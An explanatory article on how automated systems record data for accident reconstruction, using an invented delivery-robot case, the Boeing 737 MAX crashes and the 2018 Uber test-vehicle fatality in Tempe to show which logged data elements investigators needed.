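# Recording failures of automated systems: missing data elements and the design of logs for reconstruction

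## What a failure record is and what investigators need from it

A failure record is the data that an automated system saves about its own operation, for people to read after something has gone wrong. Reconstruction uses such records and physical evidence to establish what happened in a failure and why. Airliners must carry flight recorders. Most new cars have an event data recorder (EDR), a function that saves a short record of the car's motion and the driver's inputs around a crash. Lange, Kelly and colleagues report in *Data Requirements for Post-Crash Analyses of Collisions* that about 96% of new American passenger vehicles had one by model year 2013. Few rules cover other automated systems, so the makers of delivery robots and warehouse vehicles choose what those machines record.

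Take an invented case. A delivery robot is carrying groceries down a residential street at 5 km/h. It leaves the pavement to get round some bins, drives into the door of a parked car, backs off and carries on with its round. The owner finds the dent that evening, and a neighbour's doorbell camera has caught the robot leaving. An investigator who visits the robot's operator will ask:

- Who or what was in control: the robot's own software, or a remote operator with a joystick?
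- What did the sensors measure in the seconds before contact?
- How did the software interpret those measurements? Did it register a car, something else, or nothing?
- What did it decide to do?
- What did the motors and brakes do, compared with what the software commanded?
- Which software version was running?

Arnold and Perren (2022) give a similar list for automated vehicles in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report by the research company TRL for the British transport department. They add whether the vehicle was inside the conditions its designers intended it for, and whether all its systems were working. They also want investigators to compare the objects the system detected, with their positions and headings, against evidence from the scene, witnesses and cameras, because a complete log can still be wrong. If the robot's log puts the parked car half a metre to the left of its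 measured position, the fault probably lies in how the robot located itself or the car, not in its steering. Investigators also need to know which software was running, because makers change a machine's behaviour by updating it, and a robot examined a week later may no longer behave as it did when it made the dent.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for the records kept by an "ethical black box", a robot's counterpart of a flight recorder. Its sample record, for a simple wheeled robot, contains the date and time, the battery level, the angles of the two wheels, readings from eight infrared sensors, and a decision with code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". Six of the sensors read 0.05, while numbers 6 and 7 read 0.23 and 0.15, so a reader can see roughly what prompted the decision. The draft has optional fields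 for the value that the software demanded of a motor and the value that the motor reached, but the sample contains only the value reached. An investigator therefore could not tell a bad command from a good command that the motor failed to carry out. The draft also has no dedicated field for the version of the control software.

### How a record improves a system

The purpose of recording failures is to prevent more of them. Someone notices a failure, investigators reconstruct it, and engineers correct the cause and check the correction against the recorded case. Missing data can prevent any of these steps.

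A failure can go unnoticed when a machine runs unattended. *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, discusses a hypothetical case in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road with no witnesses. Before anyone can investigate, the car has to detect that it hit something. The delivery robot's operator had the same problem and, without the doorbell camera, would have gone on believing that the round had gone well. ITU also sees value in recording near misses, which leave no physical damage.

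*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through a fictional accident in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her assistance robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot's recorder covers the previous 24 hours and has no entry for the fall. It does show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that relays data from the home's sensors, and that it repeatedly asked aloud for help with this. From those entries, the investigators conclude that the fall detection lacked data it relied on, and they recommend a backup link over the mobile network. Without the entries, they could not have told whether the robot failed to detect the fall or detected it and failed to record it. The recorder also shows that the robot's own sensors were producing bad data, but not why. The investigators learn the reason by interviewing the cleaner, who wiped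 the robot with disinfectant on every visit.

Engineers who don't know why a system failed have to guess what to fix. If the delivery robot's operator can't tell whether the robot failed to detect the car or detected it but turned too close to it, the company may buy better sensors when the fault is in planning software that leaves too little room.

The natural way to test a fix is to feed the recorded sensor data to the new software and see whether it now avoids the car. This works only if the record contains that data in nearly raw form. A lidar measures distance with laser light and produces a cloud of points. Lange and colleagues contrast this cloud, which takes a lot of storage, with a simple geometric description of the detected object, which takes very little. They want recorders to keep both. An entry that reads "no object" shows that the robot missed the car, but investigators can't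 use it to test whether the new software would miss it too.

Good data are not enough by themselves, either. In *NTSB Investigative Process for Crashes Involving Highly Automated Systems*, Poland and Bruce describe a 2009 collision on the Washington Metro that killed nine people. The automatic train control stopped detecting a stationary train and kept sending speed commands to the train behind it. A test that would have found the faulty track circuit had existed since near-collisions in 2005, but the transit authority had never made it routine across the system.

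### Data elements

So far the reader of a log has had no trouble understanding it. In practice that takes work, and the unit of the work is the data element: one recorded quantity with a defined name, unit, range, accuracy, sampling rate and recording period. The words "automation on" in a log don't amount to one. A full definition of automation status for the delivery robot might look like this (the values are invented):

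| Part of the definition | Automation status |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Who or what is commanding the wheels at this moment |
| Permitted values | 0 = nobody, robot parked; 1 = remote operator; 2 = software; 3 = software, with a request for an operator to take over; 4 = software, making an emergency stop; 9 = status unavailable |
| Unit | None (a code) |
| Accuracy | Each change appears within 0.1 s of happening |
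| Sampling rate | 10 per second |
| Recording period | From 30 s before the event to 10 s after it |

Each line records a fact that people might otherwise dispute after a crash. Without the value 9, investigators could mistake a broken status signal for a sign that the robot was parked. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), an EDR rule from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), similarly requires the EDR to record a sensor's failure if the sensor has failed at the time of recording. The ten seconds recorded after the event would show whether a remote operator took over and drove the robot away from the car.

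A continuous quantity also needs a resolution, the smallest step that the record can express. In July 2026 the international associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers proposed a definition for time to collision in emergency-braking events, with a range of 0 to 5.0 seconds and a resolution of 0.1 seconds, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Such definitions are still under negotiation for cars, although cars have had recorders for decades.

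If a rival maker's robot also hits a parked car, both logs might read "automation on, speed 1.4, obstacle 0.8" but mean different things. One maker may write "on" only when the software steers, while the other also writes it when a remote operator steers and the software only brakes. One speed may be in metres per second and the other in kilometres per hour, and 0.8 may be a probability in one log and a distance in metres in the other. Investigators then cannot compare the two logs, or pool a hundred like them to look for a pattern.

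The draft standard from Winfield and colleagues has this weakness. It lets each maker or operator number decisions in its own way, so code 0020 could mean a left turn in one robot and a full stop in another, and it gives no unit for the infrared readings. Agreeing on formats would fix these problems, but it would not fully fix the problem for anything that software infers. Companies may model data from the same sensor very differently, as *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) points out, so two logs can define "pedestrian" identically and still apply the word to different things.

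Part 563, the US rule on the contents of event data recorders (EDRs) in cars, sets only a minimum, and makers differ widely in what they record beyond it. *NHTSA Crash Investigation Sampling System Event Data Recorder Data Element Benchmarking Study* (Firey, 2025) compared the EDRs of 15 makers for the US road safety regulator and found between 9 and 405 additional data elements per maker. Only about half of the makers recorded the status of driver-assistance functions, so whether an investigator can learn from the EDR that such a function was on depends partly on who made the car.

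### How recorders save data

A time-series record contains values that the system samples at a fixed rate, such as speed measured ten times a second. An event record is a time-stamped entry that the system writes when something changes, such as when an operator takes over. TRL describes the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) as a log of time-stamped flags, which makes it a set of event records.

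The robot standard uses both forms. In its example, the recorder stores motor and sensor values every two seconds and a camera frame every ten. It also stores a user's command to halt as a separate entry at 27.1 seconds past the minute, between the samples at 26 and 28. A two-second interval is too long for recording a collision. At 5 km/h the delivery robot covers 2.8 metres between samples, and most of what an investigator cares about could happen in that time.

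Event entries are small and precise, but they depend heavily on the clock. In the same example, the command to resume has the same time stamp as the halt, though it evidently came some twelve seconds later. This is only a slip in a draft, and a reader can spot it from the order of the entries, but an investigator merging logs from two machines would have no such order to go by. Lange and colleagues therefore suggest a shared clock such as GPS time. EDRs don't help much here, since UNECE's regulation excludes the date and time of the event from its scope.

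Storage is finite, so most recorders discard nearly everything. They write to a ring buffer, which overwrites its oldest data once full, and save its contents permanently only when a set condition, called a trigger, is met. Under UNECE's regulation the triggers include a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds and the firing of an airbag. The permanent memory must have room for at least three events, and the recorder locks the data from an airbag firing so that later events can't replace it.

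With that speed trigger, the delivery robot would not save a record of hitting the parked car. The robot was moving at 5 km/h, so even a dead stop would change its speed by only 5 km/h, too little to set off the trigger, and the buffer would keep overwriting old data. Recording continuously without a trigger would also lose the collision. A memory that holds 400 records and adds one every two seconds covers only about the last 13 minutes, and the owner didn't find the dent until the evening.

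How far back should the buffer reach? General Motors' early pre-crash records, in some 1999 models, covered five seconds, and Lange and colleagues report that the figure came from the spare memory in an existing airbag module. They try to derive a better one from physics. An automated car travelling at 85 mph (38.0 m/s) slides on an unexpectedly slippery patch, leaves the road and hits a tree at 20 mph (8.9 m/s). With a friction coefficient μ of 0.2, the car slows at μg, or 1.96 m/s², and the slide lasts

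t = (v_initial − v_final) / μg = (38.0 − 8.9) / 1.96 ≈ 15 s.

That is a fair upper limit for the skid, but causes can begin much earlier, since a driver may have stopped paying attention minutes before. The makers' proposals of July 2026 include recording distraction warnings from the 240 seconds before the collision and drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before it. A long window takes little storage if the recorder stores each warning as an event record.

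Telematics is data that a vehicle sends wirelessly to its maker, and fleet operators and insurers run similar systems. This data can survive when the vehicle's recorder is wrecked or its buffer is overwritten, but it tends to be sparse. Arnold and Perren find that fleet systems commonly send periodic updates of position and speed, plus messages about particular driving events. Investigators usually have to ask a company for the data, and Arnold and Perren report that British police often don't know it exists and so never ask.

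### What happened, and why

Suppose the delivery robot had a recorder that logged position, speed and motor commands ten times a second. The investigator could then tell that the robot hit the car straight on at 5 km/h, with no braking command before contact. But these data would not distinguish between three faults that need different repairs: a sensor that got no return from a glossy black door, software that classified the door as a plastic bag, and a planner that located the car correctly but predicted that it would pull away.

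A record of motion and commands shows what happened, but to show why, it must also include the software's internal state at a given moment, such as detected objects, predictions, confidence, mode and chosen action. Lange and colleagues ask for sensor data, classification data (how the vehicle interpreted its surroundings, limited to what it used in deciding) and decisional data (the planned path and the resulting commands). *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) would add the software's confidence in each detection and the risk it assigned to each plan it considered, including the rejected plans, which are easy to overlook. If the robot's software put the risk of squeezing past the car at 1% and the risk of waiting in the road at 3%, it chose as designed, and engineers should look at where the 1% came from.

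*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning before an accident would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it decided wrongly. That seems too strong. A log can contain a neural network's output, such as "plastic bag, confidence 0.7", without showing how the network arrived at it. Finding that out takes experiments on the software, preferably with the recorded inputs. Internal states also would not have contained any record of the disinfectant in Rose's flat. The paper is more careful about practical details, leaving open which data to record, how often and over what period.

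How much of the explanation for a crash lies in the machine depends on how much of the driving it does. Engineers grade this on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 0 the driver does everything, at Level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 (partial automation) it does both while the driver supervises throughout. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 systems don't need that person but operate only under defined conditions, while Level 5 systems operate under all conditions. Because the driver must supervise at Level 2, an investigator of a Level 2 crash needs a record of the driver as well as the software, including which warnings the car gave and whether the driver was watching the road.

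## How flight recorders exposed the Boeing 737 MAX's automation

Pilots share control of an airliner with software, and its flight recorder keeps data on both. Aviation's rules call each data element a "parameter".

### From five data elements to 88

The United States first required flight data recording on commercial aircraft in 1958, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*. The early recorders stored five quantities on metal foil or wire: altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and time. These show an aircraft's rough path but not what the pilots did. Amendments in 1987 required 6, 11 or 17 data elements depending on the aircraft's age, according to a later summary by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

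The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) extended the list again, after accidents to two Boeing 737s. Both aircraft had carried recorders, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, wanted future recorders to also store sideways acceleration, the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces. With those data, an investigator can check whether the rudder moved because a pilot pressed the pedal. In its proposal for the new list, the FAA also hoped the industry would use the data to spot trends and modify aircraft before an accident.

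The current US rule, 14 CFR 121.344, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, requires aircraft built after 11 October 1991 to record 34 data elements, those built after 18 August 2000 to record 57, and those built after 19 August 2002 to record 88. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008) extended the requirements for that model to cover its yaw damper, a device that steadies side-to-side swings, and a standby valve for the rudder.

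Besides listing the data elements, the rule has an appendix that gives the range, accuracy, resolution and recording interval of each one. The recorder must run continuously from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, so recording doesn't depend on a trigger that an unusual accident might fail to set off. The airline must keep the last 25 hours of data. Aircraft built since April 2010 need a recorder that meets a federal technical standard, and every recorder needs a device that helps searchers find it under water. PlaneFYI describes the memory as able to survive extreme impact, fire, pressure and seawater. The airline must also keep the documents needed to convert recorded values into engineering units, because without them a recorded number could be as ambiguous as the delivery robots' "0.8".

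### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) relies heavily on the flight data recorder. Searchers recovered the recorder's memory three days after the crash. It held 1,790 data elements, about twenty times the US minimum, and covered 19 flights over some 69 hours.

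The report traces the crash to a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it to compensate for the MAX's engines, which are larger than those on earlier 737s and affected the plane's handling at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acts only when the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the measured angle exceeds a threshold that varies with speed.

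The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Neither the pilots' manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS.

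The recorder stored the two sensors' readings separately. From the take-off run to the end of the recording, the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right. The disagreement alone didn't show which sensor was wrong, but seconds after they read 18° and −3°, the aircraft was flying at over 300 knots, far too fast for the stall that the left sensor implied. Data from earlier flights also pointed to the left sensor, because the 21° difference first appeared on the flight before the accident, straight after an engineer in Denpasar had replaced that sensor. A recorder that kept only the last flight would not have shown when the difference began.

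To separate the software's actions from the crew's, investigators compared three more traces: automatic trim commands, the pilots' electric trim commands and the position of the stabiliser. Position is in units of one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down. The captain had kept it above 5 for most of the flight. Then he handed control to the first officer, and within a minute the traces ran as follows:

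| Time (UTC) | Software, nose down | First officer, nose up | Stabiliser afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | – | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | – | 1 s | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | about 3 s | 1 s | 2.9 |
| 23:31:19 | – | 4 s | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | – | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | – | 2 s | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | – | 0.3 |
| 23:31:46 | – | 2 s | not reported |

In those 48 seconds the software commanded nose-down trim for about 23 seconds and the first officer commanded nose-up trim for 10. The recording stopped at 23:31:54. If the recorder had stored only the stabiliser's position, investigators would have seen a steady move towards nose-down that a pilot, a faulty motor or the software could have caused. The recorder also stored the force on the control column, number 88 on the US list. That force reached 103 pounds (about 46 kg) as the first officer pulled back, well over the 75 pounds that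 certification rules allow.

The recording continued for a little over six minutes after the last flap retraction. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots in that period. The timing of the commands helps to identify MCAS as their source. The first four times the captain made a correction in this period, the next automatic command came about five seconds after he released the switch, which is the delay built into MCAS. A record with one sample every ten seconds would not have shown this pattern.

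On the previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the crew had faced the same false reading, switched off the electric trim motor and landed safely. KNKT could tell that they had switched off the motor because the flight recorder captured both the automatic trim commands and the stabiliser's movement, and the last command in the sequence produced no movement.

### The second crash and the redesign

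On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX 8, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crash killed 157 people, according to the Ethiopian state news agency ENA (2022). The aircraft's recorder again showed MCAS acting on a false reading. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* counts four nose-down activations, all triggered by the left sensor. On Lion Air flight 610, the sensor's offset was present from the take-off run and stayed constant, as one would expect from a badly calibrated sensor. On flight 302, however, the left sensor's values went wrong suddenly, just after the aircraft left the ground, according to Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*.

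The Lion Air data revealed the hazard quickly but did not prevent the second crash, because the software repair was still unfinished. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, six days after searchers recovered the recorder's memory, and began work with Boeing on new MCAS software that month. The agency let the aircraft keep flying and grounded it only on 13 March 2019, after comparing the two flight profiles and seeing physical evidence from the Ethiopian crash site.

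The recording also contradicted assumptions behind the original design. Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds, and had assumed that they would then trim away the force on the column. On flight 610, the captain pulled back within two seconds of the first activation but used the trim switch only after MCAS had run for ten seconds. Neither crew consistently trimmed the force away. When investigators recreated the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator, short bursts of nose-up trim let the nose-down commands accumulate until the pilots could no longer hold altitude by pulling on the column.

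KNKT describes three main changes Boeing made to MCAS, which correspond to problems the recorder had captured. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5° or more, so the 21° difference on flight 610 would have kept it off. It makes only one nose-down input for each high-angle event. It can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the column.

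### Why the sensors were wrong

Investigators agreed on what MCAS did with the bad reading from the Ethiopian sensor, but the recorder data did not settle why the reading was bad. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the fault to the heating of the vane, the part that turns with the airflow, and thought an electrical or electronic problem the most likely cause, AirInsight reports. The NTSB found that something, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and torn it off, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out evidence it had supplied. The French investigators, BEA (2023), also refer to the vane's rupture but agreed with the Ethiopians about MCAS.

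In the Lion Air case, searchers never identified any part of the left sensor in the wreckage. KNKT therefore had to reconstruct the sensor's history from paperwork, which provided limited evidence.

The sensor came second-hand from the right side of a Malindo Air 737-900ER. That older model's recorder does not store the right-hand angle of attack, airspeed or altitude, so investigators had to infer the sensor's earlier faults from gaps in another data element. Xtra Aerospace, a repair firm in Florida, fitted a new vane in late 2017 and recorded the test results as satisfactory on its work order. But the firm used a measuring instrument with a "relative" mode, which subtracts a chosen offset from every reading, and had no written instructions for using it on this job. Investigators showed that leaving the instrument's switch in that mode could put the same error into both of the sensor's internal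 channels without any of the repair tests detecting it. KNKT concluded that Xtra had most likely miscalibrated the sensor, but could not establish the switch's position during the repair.

The installation test in Denpasar was one more chance to catch the error. After fitting the sensor, the engineer had to move the vane to its upper stop, centre and lower stop and read the angle at each. The maintenance firm's procedures required him to record the values, but he did not. He said the result was satisfactory and gave investigators photographs as evidence. One showed a cockpit display with a time before the replacement sensor had arrived, and the photographs of the test readings were of a different aircraft. Boeing and the NTSB tried the same test on a sensor with a deliberate error of about 33°. At the centre position it read −31.9° instead of 0° ± 5°, an obvious failure, and KNKT judged that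 the test would also have revealed an error of 21°. But KNKT could not determine whether the engineer had done the test properly. Values recorded at the time would have been much better evidence, though they could also have been invented.

The logbook was also incomplete. After the flight to Jakarta, the crew reported disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light. They did not mention that the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had run throughout the flight, or that they had switched off the trim motor. They also could not report an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, because the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. Boeing had intended the alert for every MAX. The engineers in Jakarta therefore flushed air-data lines and cleaned a connector, and the next crew took off without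 being warned of the stick shaker or the trim problem.

The flight data recorder had logged a 21° difference between the left and right angle-of-attack sensors throughout the aircraft's previous flight, which reached Jakarta more than seven hours before flight 610 took off. Under Indonesian rules, that previous flight was a serious incident that required an investigation, but the captain's report did not make it sound like one, and nobody looked at the data until after the crash.

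### How far aviation's model transfers

Storage would not prevent the delivery robot from carrying a similar recorder. If it recorded 88 values ten times a second, at four bytes each, 25 hours of driving would fill about 320 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Raw camera and lidar data would need far more. The expensive parts of the aviation model are the armoured memory and the investigation. Specialists from Indonesia, Australia, Singapore, the United States and Boeing helped read flight 610's data. No one will assemble such a team for a minor accident such as a dented car door, so cheap machines need software that routinely checks their logs and flags oddities, such as two sensors that disagree for an entire trip. Such software would have helped Lion Air as well.

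A common list of required data elements is harder to agree on when there are many manufacturers, and US road rules have no such list for automation. A list is also hard to keep current. The NTSB wanted the extra data elements on 737s by the end of 1995, but the FAA did not issue its rule until July 1997 and gave airlines until August 2001 to upgrade older aircraft. A robot's software could change dozens of times in six years. The eCFR list also omits the software version, which matters more for a robot updated every two weeks than for an airliner, whose manufacturer must get design changes approved. A rule for frequently updated products would work better if it specified general kinds of data, such as commands, results and versions, and required each manufacturer to publish exact definitions with every release.

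The greatest difference is in the software. MCAS follows a fairly simple rule with six inputs, including flap position, angle of attack and airspeed. Anyone who has the inputs and knows the rule can work out what it should have done, so KNKT could explain its behaviour without a log of its internal state. A neural network's calculations are far too complex to work out this way, so the delivery robot's recorder would also have to store the network's internal state.

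## How Uber's own logs explained the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system (ADS). The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. Uber's computers had stored much of the software's internal state, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses that log to explain why the car did not brake. Investigators needed the log because they could not have worked out the ADS's decisions from a simple rule, as KNKT did with MCAS.

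### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV carried a lidar on its roof, eight radars and a set of cameras. The software combined their data to detect objects and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle, or "other" if it could not identify the object. It then predicted the object's path and planned a path for the SUV to avoid it. The log contained results from all these steps. The SUV was traveling just under the 45 mph limit in the right-hand of two through lanes, and the woman was crossing from the left where there was no crosswalk.

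| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Object class | Predicted path | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No response |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between left lane and stationary | Slow down for a right turn ahead |
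| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way | Steer round it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Suppress braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sound an alert and slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel, ADS disengages |

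The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The radar had detected the woman when the SUV was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian. Some of its classifications lasted only a fraction of a second, so a recorder that took one sample a second would have missed most of the changes in classification.

### Why the predicted path kept going wrong

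The software predicted each object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal depended on the object's class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. The tracking history consisted of the positions where the sensors had already detected the object. When the class changed, the software treated the object as new and did not use its history. If the new class was "other", the object had no goal either, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

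The predictions in the table follow from these rules. At 4.2 seconds the software classified the object as a vehicle and, without a history, predicted that it would stand still. By 3.9 seconds the object had kept the same class long enough to have a short history, and the software predicted that it would drive along the left lane. When the class changed again, the prediction went back to "stationary". Neither prediction put the object in the SUV's path.

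A rough calculation from the road's dimensions shows that the discarded positions would have been useful. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the woman was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which begins about 20 feet from that kerb, so she was moving at nearly 6 feet a second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.4 seconds and enter the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the log first records her as partly in the SUV's path. A straight line through the two positions would therefore have predicted the conflict while the SUV was still 243 feet away and needed only about 70 feet to stop under full braking.

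Keeping the history might not have been enough, though. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the class remained "bicycle" and the software still predicted movement along the left lane, so it seems to have given the goal more weight than the woman's actual movement. Classifying her as a pedestrian would not have supplied the right goal, because the software wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her speed, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. A log that recorded the object's class but not its predicted path would not have revealed this second problem.

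### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted for the first time that the object would be fully in the SUV's path. Its plan to steer round the object, made 0.3 seconds earlier, no longer worked. Uber's design classed this as an emergency, defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³.

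In an emergency, the software first suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. Uber relied on the operator to take over if the danger was real, but the software did not alert her when the suppression began.

After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to lessen the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. The operator turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert. She had looked up about a second before the crash, so she was probably reacting to what she saw.

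How much did the suppression matter? With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the car would have needed

t = 7 / 5 = 1.4 s

to reach its maximum deceleration, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced its speed by roughly ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph. It would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. On these figures, the late prediction did more harm than the suppression, and removing the suppression without raising the jerk limit would have achieved little.

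Uber's first explanation was less specific than the final account. According to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which summarises the early findings, the company said it did not enable emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. An engineer who knew only that might just switch emergency braking on. The final account identifies three separate design choices: the delay, the limits and the decision not to brake hard just to soften an impact.

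Even this detailed log has a gap at the end. The software planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, but because of a slight communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the car began to carry out the plan before the operator took the wheel.

### What speed, braking and steering would have shown

The SUV also had Volvo's factory-installed recording modules, which stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. Their motion data agreed with Uber's. An investigator could have established from motion and driver inputs alone that the SUV was within the speed limit, that it did not brake hard before impact, and that the driver steered at the last moment and braked afterwards.

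The SUV slowed from 44.8 to 39 mph in the last four seconds. It began slowing because its route included a right turn at the next junction, and the software had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. An investigator with only the speed data could have mistaken the slowing for a weak response to the woman, because only the record of planned actions shows the reason for it.

The log also shows that the radar detected the woman more than three seconds before she became visible in the video from the forward-facing cameras, which was only about two seconds before impact. The video alone could have led people to conclude that the sensors failed to detect someone in dark clothes at night. It also made the road look darker than it was. When police repeated the scene four nights later, with an officer standing in for the woman, the officer driving the SUV could see the stand-in from 637 feet away.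 This is a best case, because the SUV was moving at only 5 mph and the driver knew what to look for, but NTSB investigators at the site also found the visibility considerably better than in the video.

The logged internal state showed that the system had detected the pedestrian but failed in classification, prediction and emergency response. Investigators also needed Uber to explain its design. The log could show that the system suppressed braking for a second, but not that Uber had designed it to do so because of false alarms.

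### What the operator was doing

Uber had also installed a camera to film the operator, and its video helped explain the crash. The NTSB found that she spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected the woman, and kept looking down for 5 seconds.

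The camera had filmed the operator putting a phone in the console before the drive, but after that the phone was out of view. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the SUV's tablet, on which operators marked unusual events for Uber's engineers. The video alone could not have ruled out this explanation, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes and that it had displayed nothing that needed a response. Streaming records obtained by the police showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

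The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS.

### The company's part, and its repairs

The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it listed were the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

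According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's group had a technical system safety team but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Supervisors seldom checked the video of operators, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in the eleven months to February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video, although she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. As at Lion Air, the company was storing data that might have warned it of a problem but apparently did not check it.

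The software's difficulty with people crossing outside crosswalks was also foreseeable. Uber's test vehicles had covered the route about 50,000 times, operators often encountered such pedestrians, and Uber trained them for these encounters. The company also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

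Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. Many of its changes match problems that the records had exposed:

| Problem in the records | Uber's change |
|---|---|
| A new class erased the tracking history | The software uses all earlier positions, whatever the class |
| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal | Crossing the road there is a possible goal |
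| Braking suppressed for one second | Uber shortened the suppression, then removed it |
| No hard braking unless it would prevent the collision | The car also brakes hard to soften an impact, with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ |
| Nobody noticed that the operator looked away | Two operators, and a camera that triggers a chime and a report to a supervisor |

With the new jerk limit, the car could reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. Uber also moved its own radars to a different frequency, then kept Volvo's emergency braking active during automated driving. It set up a separate safety department and began introducing a formal safety management system, a process it expected to take four or five years.

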